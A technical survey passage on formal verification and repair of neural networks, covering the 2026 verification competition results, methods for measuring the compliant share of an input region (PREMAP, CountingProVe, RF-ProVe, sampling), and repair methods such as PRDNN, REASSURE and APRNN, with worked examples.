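The 2026 verification competition is the best recent evidence of what these methods can do. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, grouped into 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition was smaller, with 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

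α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with the β method for split units, won again. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Nearly a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers. It solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

| Networks | Weights and biases | Problems | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
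| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 100% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | about 100 s | 88.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | about 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 8 min | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | about 100 s | 61.5% |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the problems for that network. The share solved also depends on which problems the organisers and participants choose. One set of 60 deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

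Proofs are generally harder to obtain than counterexamples. All 36 traffic-sign problems that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples, and no tool proved a property on any of the traffic-sign problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. Some of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

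Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 fail. The problems included property 8, on which Reluplex had spent about 11 hours. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, also came second overall, with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Because verifiers can contain errors, the competition deducted 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awarded for a correct one. An "unknown" scored nothing.

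### Same bounds, different faults

Even exact bounds do not show where a network fails or how often. Suppose the example network's output must stay between -0.8 and -0.4. Its exact range, [-1, -0.5], shows that the output never goes above -0.4 but does go below -0.8 somewhere. The range does not show that this happens for every x above 0.8, which is 70% of the region.

Now take another network over the same region:

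y = -0.5 - 50 ReLU(x - 0.99) + 100 ReLU(x - 1) - 50 ReLU(x - 1.01)

Its output is -0.5 everywhere except in a narrow dip around x = 1, where it falls to -1. The range is again [-1, -0.5], but the output is below -0.8 only between x = 0.996 and x = 1.004, which is 0.8% of the region.

A counterexample gives one input where the network fails, such as x = 1.5 for the first network or x = 1 for the second, but it does not show how far the fault extends. A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample. To map the fault, it would have to continue and sort the rest of the region into correct, faulty and undecided parts. A verifier also keeps the weights fixed, whereas repair methods can use bounds with the weights treated as unknowns.

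## Measuring how much of the region behaves correctly

Suppose again that the example network's output must stay between -0.8 and -0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. The preimage of the allowed outputs is [0.5, 0.8], so the output is allowed on 30% of the region. For the network with the narrow dip, the figure is 99.2%.

A *quantitative property* adds a required share p to an ordinary property:

volume of {x in R : N(x) is in S} ≥ p × volume of R.

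Here "volume" means length for one input, area for two, and so on. The example network satisfies this for p = 0.3 but not for p = 0.5. If we have the exact pieces, we can add up the volumes of the compliant parts. If there are too many pieces to list, we can instead approximate the preimage, count violations or draw samples.

### Approximating the preimage from inside and outside

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the linear relaxation that verifiers use. Verifiers reduce an affine bound to its worst value over the region, but PREMAP keeps the whole function and finds the inputs where it is at least zero.

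In the example, the requirement means that two quantities must not be negative:

g_1 = y + 0.8
g_2 = -0.4 - y

Relaxing the second ReLU gave -x + k(x - 1) ≤ y ≤ -0.5x - 0.25, for any slope k from 0 to 1. Therefore

g_1 ≥ 0.8 - x + k(x - 1)
g_2 ≥ 0.5x - 0.15.

The network complies wherever both right-hand sides are at least zero. The second is positive throughout the region, and with k = 0 the first is at least zero up to x = 0.8. Both conditions therefore hold on [0.5, 0.8], which is exactly the preimage. In general, each inequality on the outputs produces one linear inequality on the inputs, and these inequalities, together with the limits of the region, define a polytope. Every input in the polytope complies, so it approximates the preimage from inside and is called an *under-approximation*.

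Upper bounds on g_1 and g_2 give an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole preimage but may include other inputs. Here g_1 ≤ 0.55 - 0.5x, which is negative for x above 1.1, so all those inputs fail. The remaining interval, [0.5, 1.1], is the over-approximation, and it includes the faulty inputs between 0.8 and 1.1.

Only the inside approximation can prove that at least a share p of the region complies, because the preimage is at least as large as any set inside it. The outside approximation fills 60% of the region although only 30% complies, so it can't prove that at least half does. It can still refute a claim that at least 70% complies, because it limits the share to at most 60%.

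### Enlarging the inside approximation

The slope k makes a large difference to the result:

| Slope k | Inputs proved compliant | Share of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% |

With k = 1, the relaxation gave the exact minimum of y, but here it proves nothing. The slope that gives the best bound for the worst input may not give the best bound on the volume.

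PREMAP therefore adjusts the slopes to make the polytope as large as possible. Computing a polytope's volume exactly is slow in many dimensions, so the program draws N random points from the region. Simply counting the points inside the polytope would not work, because the count changes in jumps and gives gradient steps no direction. The program instead maximises a smooth version of the count:

(1/N) × the sum over all points x_j of σ(the smallest bound at x_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-t)).

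A point well inside the polytope adds almost 1 to the sum, and a point far outside adds almost 0. Sampling doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct polytope.

If one polytope covers too little of the preimage, PREMAP splits the region and computes a polytope for each part. It always splits the part with the largest estimated gap between polytope and preimage. The parts do not overlap, so PREMAP can add the polytopes' volumes, and the user can stop at any time with a valid result. As in verification, PREMAP can split either an input's range or an unstable unit. On a pole-balancing controller, splitting inputs reached the target with 3 polytopes, compared with 106 for splitting units. For images with 784 pixels, PREMAP splits units because testing a split on every input takes too much memory.

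Once the method has split every unstable unit, its approximation equals the preimage, and it can then also prove that a quantitative property is false. However, Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume exact volumes, while their algorithm estimates them from samples. Every input in the polytopes is guaranteed to comply, but the reported percentage is usually an estimate.

### Results on controllers and images

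Zhang and colleagues report *coverage*, the share of the true preimage that the polytopes contain. This differs from the share of the region that complies. In the example, the polytope [0.5, 0.7] would have 67% coverage but fill only 20% of the region.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
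| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Moon landing | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits, each pixel ±0.07 | 784 | 600 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| Digits, each pixel ±0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

The program stopped when it reached its target of 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others. An exact method from 2020 took 53 minutes for the parking network and 106 minutes for collision avoidance. The parking comparison overstates how hard it is to get exact answers, because the parking network has only two inputs and 20 ReLUs, and SyReNN takes about 0.1 seconds to list the pieces of a 300-ReLU network on a plane.

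Zhang and colleagues also tested quantitative properties directly. In one scenario, the aircraft climbs while the intruder descends, and "clear of conflict" is the correct advice. PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to find polytopes filling 90.8% of the region, more than the required 90%. The remaining 9.2% may or may not contain faults.

Images are harder when an attacker can change a patch of pixels to any value. For a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of a digit, one polytope covered the whole region in under 3 seconds. For a 4 × 4 patch, coverage was only 43% after more than 8 minutes.

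Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, present a faster version, PREMAP2, that also handles convolutional networks. The original preferred units that divide the sampled points evenly. PREMAP2 prefers units whose relaxation is loosest, and it draws new samples when a part has too few left. They tested patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on traffic signs, with a target coverage of 90% and a limit of ten minutes:

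| Method | Finished, fully connected network | Finished, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |

ProbSpec, another method from 2025, splits only inputs, which explains its low figures on images. PREMAP2 also reports confidence intervals for its volumes, most of which were less than one percentage point wide with 2,000 samples.

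### Counting violations

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs in a region violate a property. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimals so that there are finitely many, and define the *violation rate* as the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the property. If x in the example is rounded to two decimals, the region contains 101 inputs. The 70 from 0.81 to 1.50 violate the requirement, so the violation rate is 69.3%, close to the 70% for continuous inputs.

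Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in the region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If either answer is no, the rate is 0% or 100%. If both are yes, the method halves the region and repeats the checks on each half. In the example, [1, 1.5] fails completely after the first cut, and [0.5, 0.75] complies completely after the second. Further cuts get closer to 0.8 but would never reach it without rounding.

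The problem is #P-complete, meaning that it belongs to #P and is as hard as any problem in that class. In tests on networks with 64 hidden ReLUs, the exact count took three to four hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five.

For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues offer a randomised method, CountingProVe. It samples violations, cuts the region at their median and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count, then scales the result up. In the example, violations lie between 0.8 and 1.5, so the median is 1.15. The right side, from 1.15 to 1.5, is 35% of the region and consists entirely of violations, which gives an estimate of 2 × 0.35 × 100% = 70%. The left side is 65% of the region and has violations on 53.8% of its length, so the estimate is again 2 × 0.65 × 53.8% = 70%.

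Real cuts are less even, so a single estimate may be far off. However, the average over all random choices equals the true rate, whatever the cuts. CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β, for a small number β. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(-β). The lowest of t independent estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(-βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(-7), or 0.8%. Applying the same method to the compliant inputs gives an upper limit.

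For ACAS Xu property 2, five networks had violation rates between 0.45% and 5.22%. The interval for each network's rate was 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide and took about four hours to compute.

### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw random inputs and count failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 independent samples are enough to estimate any violation rate to within 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. An ACAS Xu network can process that many inputs in less than a second. The intervals that CountingProVe produces in four hours are about as wide, so it has no clear advantage over sampling for these networks, though it might for violations too rare to appear in a sample.

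If no sample fails, we can bound the failure rate more tightly. With a failure rate of q, the probability that n independent samples all pass is (1 - q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. So after n samples without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.1% for 3,000 samples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* proves a general version for any confidence level. The rule holds for any network and any number of inputs, but showing that fewer than one input in a billion fails would take three billion samples.

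### Boxes with a small share of faults

Sampling can also locate the inputs on which the network behaves correctly. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduces ε-ProVe, which divides the region into boxes, samples each one, and returns a list of boxes that probably contain few faults.

RF-ProVe, the random-forest method in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aims for a shorter list. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains many small decision trees to separate the compliant inputs from the faulty ones. Each tree divides the region into boxes. If all the training inputs in a box comply, the method usually draws n fresh inputs from the box and keeps it only if these comply too. To be confident that at least a share R of the box complies, with an error probability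 of δ, it needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 1,380 inputs per box. This check reduced the faulty share of the volume returned for the formation-flying controller from 3.4% to 0.3%.

| Task | Method | Polytopes or boxes | Coverage | Faulty share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Moon landing | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
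| Moon landing | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Flying in formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Flying in formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Flying in formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target for flying in formation. The comparison does not include PREMAP2.

RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so if the method tests 1,000 bad boxes, it may accept one of them on average. ε-ProVe's formula covers all the boxes together, which takes about twice as many samples per box when there are 1,000. RF-ProVe also has a theorem about coverage, but with eight inputs and the settings used, the theorem would require more than 10^15 training inputs instead of the 20,000 used. The coverage figures in the table are therefore measurements, not guarantees.

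### Why sampling says nothing about attackers

Suppose the dip in the second network were a thousand times narrower, so that only 0.0008% of the region failed. There would be a 98% chance that 3,000 random inputs would all pass. The conclusion that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail would be correct, but an attacker could cause a failure every time by entering x = 1. Anyone who can read the weights can find this input by using the biases to work out that three units switch close to it.

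In images, random changes are also much weaker than deliberate ones. Suppose an attacker may change each of 784 pixels by up to ε, and the score of the correct class changes by c for each unit of change in any pixel. By moving every pixel in the harmful direction, the attacker lowers the score by 784εc. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their typical effect, one standard deviation, is

εc√(784/3), or about 16εc.

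The attacker's change is 48 times as large, so no realistic number of random samples would include anything like it.

Estimated volumes have the same weakness. For one digit with each pixel allowed to change by 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN stopped without a result after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that cover 100% of the box, as estimated by sampling. This does not prove robustness, because the polytopes could miss a part of the box that contains a counterexample but is so small that no sample landed in it.

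### The choice of distribution

All the shares so far weight every input in the region equally. If x falls between 0.5 and 0.8 nine times out of ten in practice, the example network complies 90% of the time, not 30%. In the box for ACAS Xu property 8, the distance to the intruder ranges from 0 to 60,760 feet, so uniform sampling places only 1.6% of intruders within 1,000 feet, where a wrong advisory leaves the least time to recover. Samples from real flights would follow a different distribution, but the result would hold only while traffic stayed similar.

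PREMAP2 lets users give each sampled input a weight w, so that likely or important inputs count for more. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the estimate becomes unreliable. Björklund and colleagues check for this with the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (sum of all w)² / (sum of all w²).

They used weights to test a network that predicts high incomes without being told a person's sex. The approximations from inside and outside show that the network predicts a high income for between 51.1% and 53.2% of women and between 66.9% and 68.5% of men, so the gap is at least 13.7 percentage points under the assumed population model. But the volumes are again estimates, and because of the weights, 100 samples were equivalent to only about four to seven unweighted ones.

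### Which method to use

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs varied in tests | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Exact rate for rounded inputs | 2 | 3 to 4 hours |
| CountingProVe | Each limit correct with 99% probability | 2 to 10 | 34 minutes to 5 hours |
| PREMAP | Every input in the polytopes complies, volume estimated | 2 to 784 | 1 second to 11 minutes |
| PREMAP2 | Same, with confidence intervals for the volume | 2 to 108 | Under a second to over 10 minutes |
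| RF-ProVe | Each box at least 99.5% compliant, with 99.9% confidence | Up to 8 | 0.3 to 66 seconds |
| Plain sampling | Failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence | Any number | n runs of the network |

Plain sampling is the obvious choice for estimating the percentage of inputs a network handles correctly under a known distribution. An engineer who wants to know where the network can be trusted needs polytopes or boxes. PREMAP's polytopes contain no faulty inputs, so they are the safer basis for a rule such as "use the network only here". RF-ProVe's boxes are fewer and easier to read, but they may contain faulty inputs.

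Approximate preimages can also guide training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) does this for networks used as evidence that a controlled system is safe. Its training procedure lists regions of inputs instead of relying on individual counterexamples, so it needs fewer rounds of verification and retraining.

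## Repair by linear programming over the exact pieces

The key points of a region show where a network's outputs are out of range. A repair tool could try to change the weights until the outputs at every key point are in range. But changing the weights usually changes the pieces too, and then checking the old key points no longer shows whether the outputs are in range across the whole region.

### One weight, two effects

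Take the small example network, y = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1), and double the weight into the second unit:

y = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x - 1).

The second unit now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Above that point the output is x - 1, so the graph rises where it used to be flat. One edit has both moved the border between two pieces and changed the function on one of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this *coupling*.

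Because of coupling, the output is not a linear function of the weights, even for a single input. At x = 0.75, with a weight of w into the second unit, the output is

-0.75 + ReLU(0.75w - 1).

It stays at -0.75 until w reaches 4/3, and then it rises. With many inputs and weights, a repair tool has to work out which units will be on for each input, and every combination leads to different equations. The problem is NP-hard even if the tool may edit only one layer. Goldberger and colleagues used a verifier to tackle it in 2020. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this method could repair an ACAS Xu network on only three inputs, even after running for a few days.

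In general, repairing a whole region is even harder, because the new weights must work for every input in it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a property. If the new weights must come from a finite list, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP. The paper conjectures that this problem is among the hardest in that class.

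Unlike edits to earlier layers, edits to the last layer move no borders, because no ReLU follows it. The outputs are weighted sums in which the new weights are the only unknowns, so a linear program can find them. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies this to networks that serve as evidence that a controlled system stays out of its unsafe states. When a new hazard appears, the method recomputes only the last layer of such a network for the affected area.

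### Two copies of the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 method, PRDNN, makes every layer as easy to edit as the last layer. It starts with two identical copies of the network and edits only the *value copy*, which computes the output. The *activation copy* runs as usual and determines which units are on. When a unit in the activation copy is on, the matching unit in the value copy outputs its own sum unchanged, even if that sum is negative; otherwise it outputs zero.

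In the example, let a be the change to the weight into the first unit, b the change to the weight into the second unit, and c the change to the second unit's bias. The edited network computes

y = -(1 + a)x on [0.5, 1]
y = -(1 + a)x + (1 + b)x - 1 + c on [1, 1.5].

The border stays at x = 1 whatever the values of a, b and c.

Sotoudeh and Thakur proved three facts about these two-copy networks, which they call *decoupled networks*:

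- If both copies have the same weights, the network computes exactly the original function.
- For any fixed input, the output is an affine function of the weights in any one layer of the value copy.
- On each linear piece of the original network, the edited network is still affine.

With the on/off states fixed, all the layers after the edited one act as a single weighted sum, so the output is an affine function of the edited layer's weights. If two layers changed at once, their unknown weights would multiply each other, so PRDNN edits one layer at a time.

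### The linear program

Write Δ for the list of changes to the chosen layer. For any input x, the new output is

N'(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ,

where the matrix J_x holds the effect of each weight on each output. For an ordinary network, this formula is only an approximation that works for small changes. For the two-copy network, it is exact for changes of any size.

A requirement of the form A N'(x) ≤ b therefore becomes

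A J_x Δ ≤ b - A N(x).

Everything except Δ is known, so these are linear inequalities. The tool collects them for all the inputs that need repair and looks for the solution that minimizes either the total change, |Δ_1| + |Δ_2| + ..., or the largest single change, max |Δ_i|.

If the solver finds a solution, the new network is guaranteed to comply at every listed input, and the change to that layer is the smallest that achieves this. If the inequalities contradict each other, no edit to that layer of the value copy can make the network comply at all of them. The computation takes polynomial time.

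For a finite list of inputs, the theory also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value copy replaces each such function with its tangent at the sum computed by the activation copy.

### From a region to its key points

To repair a region, PRDNN divides it into the pieces on which the network is affine and applies the linear program to their corners. The edited network is still affine on each piece, so linear constraints that hold at the corners hold throughout the piece. Unlike the repair of single inputs, this method works only for piecewise-linear networks. It runs in time polynomial in the number of corners.

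In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur had already reduced repairing polygons to repairing key points, using a forerunner of the two-copy network. A general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic conditions was too slow, and they did not yet use linear programming, so they changed one weight at a time and kept whichever change helped most.

Suppose the example network's output must stay between -0.8 and -0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. There are two pieces with two endpoints each, which gives four conditions:

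| Key point | Piece | Original output | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1] | -0.5 | -0.5 - 0.5a |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | -1 | -1 - a |
| 1 | [1, 1.5] | -1 | -1 - a + b + c |
| 1.5 | [1, 1.5] | -1 | -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c |

At x = 0.5, the output stays at or below -0.4 only if a is at least -0.2. At the right-hand end of the same piece, the output stays at or above -0.8 only if a is at most -0.2. So a must be exactly -0.2. With b and c left at zero, the four outputs are -0.4, -0.8, -0.8 and -0.7, so changing one weight from 1 to 0.8 completes the repair.

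*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* points out that repair tools search among continuous weights and then round the result. In this example, rounding breaks the repair because 0.8 cannot be stored exactly in binary. If the stored weight is slightly too large, the output at x = 1 falls just below -0.8, and if it is slightly too small, the output at x = 0.5 rises just above -0.4. Giving the solver slightly tighter limits than the real ones usually avoids this, but here it would leave no solution in this layer.

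### Why x = 1 counts twice

In the original network, the two formulas agree at x = 1 because the second unit's sum is zero at the point where it switches on. Editing the value copy can make the formulas disagree there.

In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, the output must lie between -1 and -0.8 at x = 0.5 and between -0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest change is a = 0.6 and b = 1.133, which gives outputs of -0.8 and -0.2. But the output now jumps at x = 1, from -1.6 on the left-hand piece to about -0.47 on the right-hand piece, because the second unit's sum in the value copy is already 1.133 when the activation copy switches the unit on.

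Putting the new weights into an ordinary network would remove the jump but undo the repair. The second unit would switch on at x = 0.47 and raise the output at x = 0.5 to about -0.73, above the limit of -0.8.

For a region, checking x = 1 only once could therefore miss a violation. Under the earlier requirement, outputs must lie between -0.8 and -0.4. With a = -0.2, b = 1 and c = -1.4, the output is -0.4 at x = 0.5, -0.8 at x = 1 by the left-hand formula, and -0.6 at x = 1.5. All three values comply, but just to the right of x = 1 the output is close to -1.2. The tool has to evaluate each piece's corners with that piece's formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur explain this in an appendix, although their worked example uses the left-hand formula for both versions of x = 1. The correct formula leads to the same repair.

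Jumps are undesirable in a controller because a tiny change in a sensor reading could cause a large change in the output. They cannot occur if PRDNN edits the last layer, because the two copies then differ only after the last ReLU and can be merged back into an ordinary network.

### PRDNN against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first adjusted all the weights until the network was correct on every repair input. The second adjusted a single layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair inputs.

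**Misclassified photographs.** SqueezeNet is an image classifier with about 728,000 weights and biases. Restricted to nine classes, it was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of a set of 752 unusually difficult ones. The repair had to correct up to 752 of these, and the ordinary photographs measured the drawdown. PRDNN and full fine-tuning both corrected all the images in the repair set:

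| Images to repair | Drawdown, PRDNN | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, PRDNN | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 8.2 to 10.2 | 1.7 min | 4.5 to 9.4 min |
| 200 | 1.1 points | 9.6 | 2.8 min | 12 to 27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 points | 11.1 to 13.8 | 4.8 min | 34 to 69 min |
| 752 | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 | 8.5 min | 82 to 153 min |

The PRDNN figures are for whichever of the ten layers had the lowest drawdown, and a bad choice of layer led to a drawdown of up to 59 points. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours for 752 images, longer than fine-tuning. For two of those layers, the solver proved that no repair existed, and for a third it ran out of time. Cautious fine-tuning caused almost no drawdown, but it left at least 72% of the repair images misclassified.

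**Foggy digits.** The next test used a digit classifier and up to 100 lines from clean images to foggy ones. PRDNN had to make every image on each line come out right, and it succeeded every time. Fine-tuning received randomly sampled images from the same lines, as many as there were key points. With 100 lines, the results were:

| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, layer 2 | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 min |
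| PRDNN, layer 3 | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 1.6 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3.1 s |

With the lower learning rate, fine-tuning raised accuracy on foggy digits from 19.5% to 79.5%, while PRDNN reached 65.5% at best. That 14-point gap is large, though Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's advantage as slight. Fine-tuning was also much faster and had less drawdown than PRDNN on layer 3. PRDNN generalised better only with the smallest repair set, of ten lines. It also provides a proof that covers every level of fog on the chosen lines, and it has no settings that can ruin the result. Fine-tuning with 50 lines and the higher learning rate got stuck and produced a network that classified only 11% of clean digits correctly.

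**ACAS Xu.** For the ten slices through the region of property 8, PRDNN needed 21 seconds to satisfy more than 150,000 key points. It edited the last layer, so the result can be written as an ordinary network. The table uses 5,466 known counterexamples from other slices and equally many inputs that the original network handled correctly:

| Method | Counterexamples fixed | Correct inputs broken |
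|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 5,176 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,250 | 650 |
| Cautious fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 5,466 | under 1% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning fixed more of these counterexamples than PRDNN did, but only PRDNN made all ten slices in the repair set comply. The random sample from those slices contained only three faulty points, which gave fine-tuning little information about the fault. The network got 181 of the sampled points wrong after full fine-tuning and between 10 and 50 wrong after cautious fine-tuning.

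### REASSURE: a patch for each faulty piece

PRDNN minimizes the change to the weights, but a small change to a weight can alter the output for inputs far from the fault. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) therefore limits the change in the outputs instead. Its method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network for each faulty piece.

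The method uses a faulty input's activation pattern to write the inequalities that define the piece containing that input. A linear program then finds an affine correction p(x) that brings all outputs on the piece into the allowed range while keeping the largest value of |p(x)| on the piece as small as possible. Fu and Li rewrote this program to use the inequalities directly instead of a list of the piece's corners, which lets REASSURE repair a piece with 784 dimensions.

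Adding p(x) everywhere would change the whole network. REASSURE therefore builds a *support network* g(x), which equals 1 on the piece and falls steeply to 0 just outside it. The complete patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K g(x) - K) - ReLU(-p(x) + K g(x) - K),

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for any input. On the piece, g(x) = 1, so the formula reduces to ReLU(p(x)) - ReLU(-p(x)), which is p(x). Where g(x) = 0, neither ReLU receives a positive sum and the patch adds nothing. The patched network is still an ordinary ReLU network, and its graph has no jumps.

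In the small example, the output on [1, 1.5] is -1 and has to rise to at least -0.8, so the smallest correction is p(x) = 0.2. On [0.5, 1], one of the smallest corrections is p(x) = 0.4x - 0.2, which changes the output to -0.6x - 0.2. Where two faulty pieces meet, both patches could act at once and correct the output twice. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first piece's correction to both pieces, then adding the difference between the two corrections on the second piece only.

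Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a digit classifier that was right on 98.0% of test images. After they repaired it on 100 of the misclassified images, its accuracy was 99.0%. The gain of one percentage point matches those 100 images, which were part of the 10,000-image test set. PRDNN reduced accuracy to 96.1%, and fine-tuning reduced it to 81.9%. Retraining with the original data also raised it to 99.0%.

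REASSURE also removed 100 watermarks from a smaller digit classifier without affecting its test accuracy of 96.8%. Watermarks are labelled images that an owner plants in a network to prove ownership. The method by Goldberger and colleagues also removed the 100 watermarks, but accuracy fell to 5.1%, even though that method minimises the change to the weights.

A test on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs comes closer to provable repair of a region. The network had to output a strong right turn whenever an intruder approached from nearby on the left, and 87 linear pieces violated this requirement. REASSURE repaired them all in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN took 26 seconds, mostly to list the corners, and accuracy fell to 85.6%, or to 70.5% when it edited the last layer. Each REASSURE patch added an average of 66 parameters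 to a network of about 3,000, so the 87 patches together had more parameters than the original network.

Patches that start at the input are too big for large image classifiers, so Fu and Li attached them to a late hidden layer of a modified AlexNet, a classifier with about 60 million parameters. This protects inputs outside the faulty piece only if their activations at that layer differ from those of inputs inside it. After they repaired the network on 50 photographs, its accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 83.1% before the repair and 68.9% after a repair with PRDNN.

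### APRNN: repair from the corners

Tao and colleagues wanted the repaired network to keep the original's layers and number of weights. Their tool, APRNN, also avoids listing the linear pieces. It changes the weights so that the whole region lies inside a single piece.

APRNN chooses a reference input and records which units it switches on. For every corner of the region, it adds linear inequalities that force each unit into the state it has at the reference input. Since a linear piece is convex, all points between the corners then lie in the same piece. The output at each corner is an affine function of the unknown weights, so APRNN can add the output requirement and solve a linear program.

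The weights may change in only one layer at a time, because unknown weights in two layers would multiply each other. Biases don't cause this problem, so they may change in every later layer too. In a deep network, changing one layer may not be enough to put all the units into the right states. In that case, APRNN fixes the states a few layers at a time before it repairs the outputs.

If the reference input in the small example is x = 1.5, where both units are on, then both must also be on at x = 0.5. Changing the second unit's bias from -1 to -0.5 achieves this. The output on [0.5, 1.5] is then -x + (x - 0.5) = -0.5, which complies everywhere. The bend moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5, the edge of the region.

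These are the outputs after the three repairs, with an input outside the region in the last column:

| Network | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -0.5 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| PRDNN | -0.4 | -0.8 | -0.7 | -0.4 |
| REASSURE | -0.5 | -0.8 | -0.8 | -1 |
| APRNN | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

Only REASSURE leaves the output at x = 3 unchanged, which is an advantage if -1 was the right answer there. If the same fault extends beyond the region, only the other two methods might correct it there.

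When PRDNN finds no solution, that proves no edit to the chosen layer of the value copy can work. APRNN's failure is less conclusive, because a different reference input or division into stages might still succeed.

### The dispute over REASSURE's guarantee

A repair method is *sound* if every network it returns satisfies the requirement. Fu and Li present a proof that REASSURE is sound. Tao and colleagues argue that it is not, and they describe three situations in which it can return a faulty network:

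- Two inputs on the same piece have conflicting requirements.
- Two regions with different requirements overlap the same faulty piece, so REASSURE adds both patches there.
- Two neighbouring faulty pieces have different requirements, and the output on their common border may satisfy neither.

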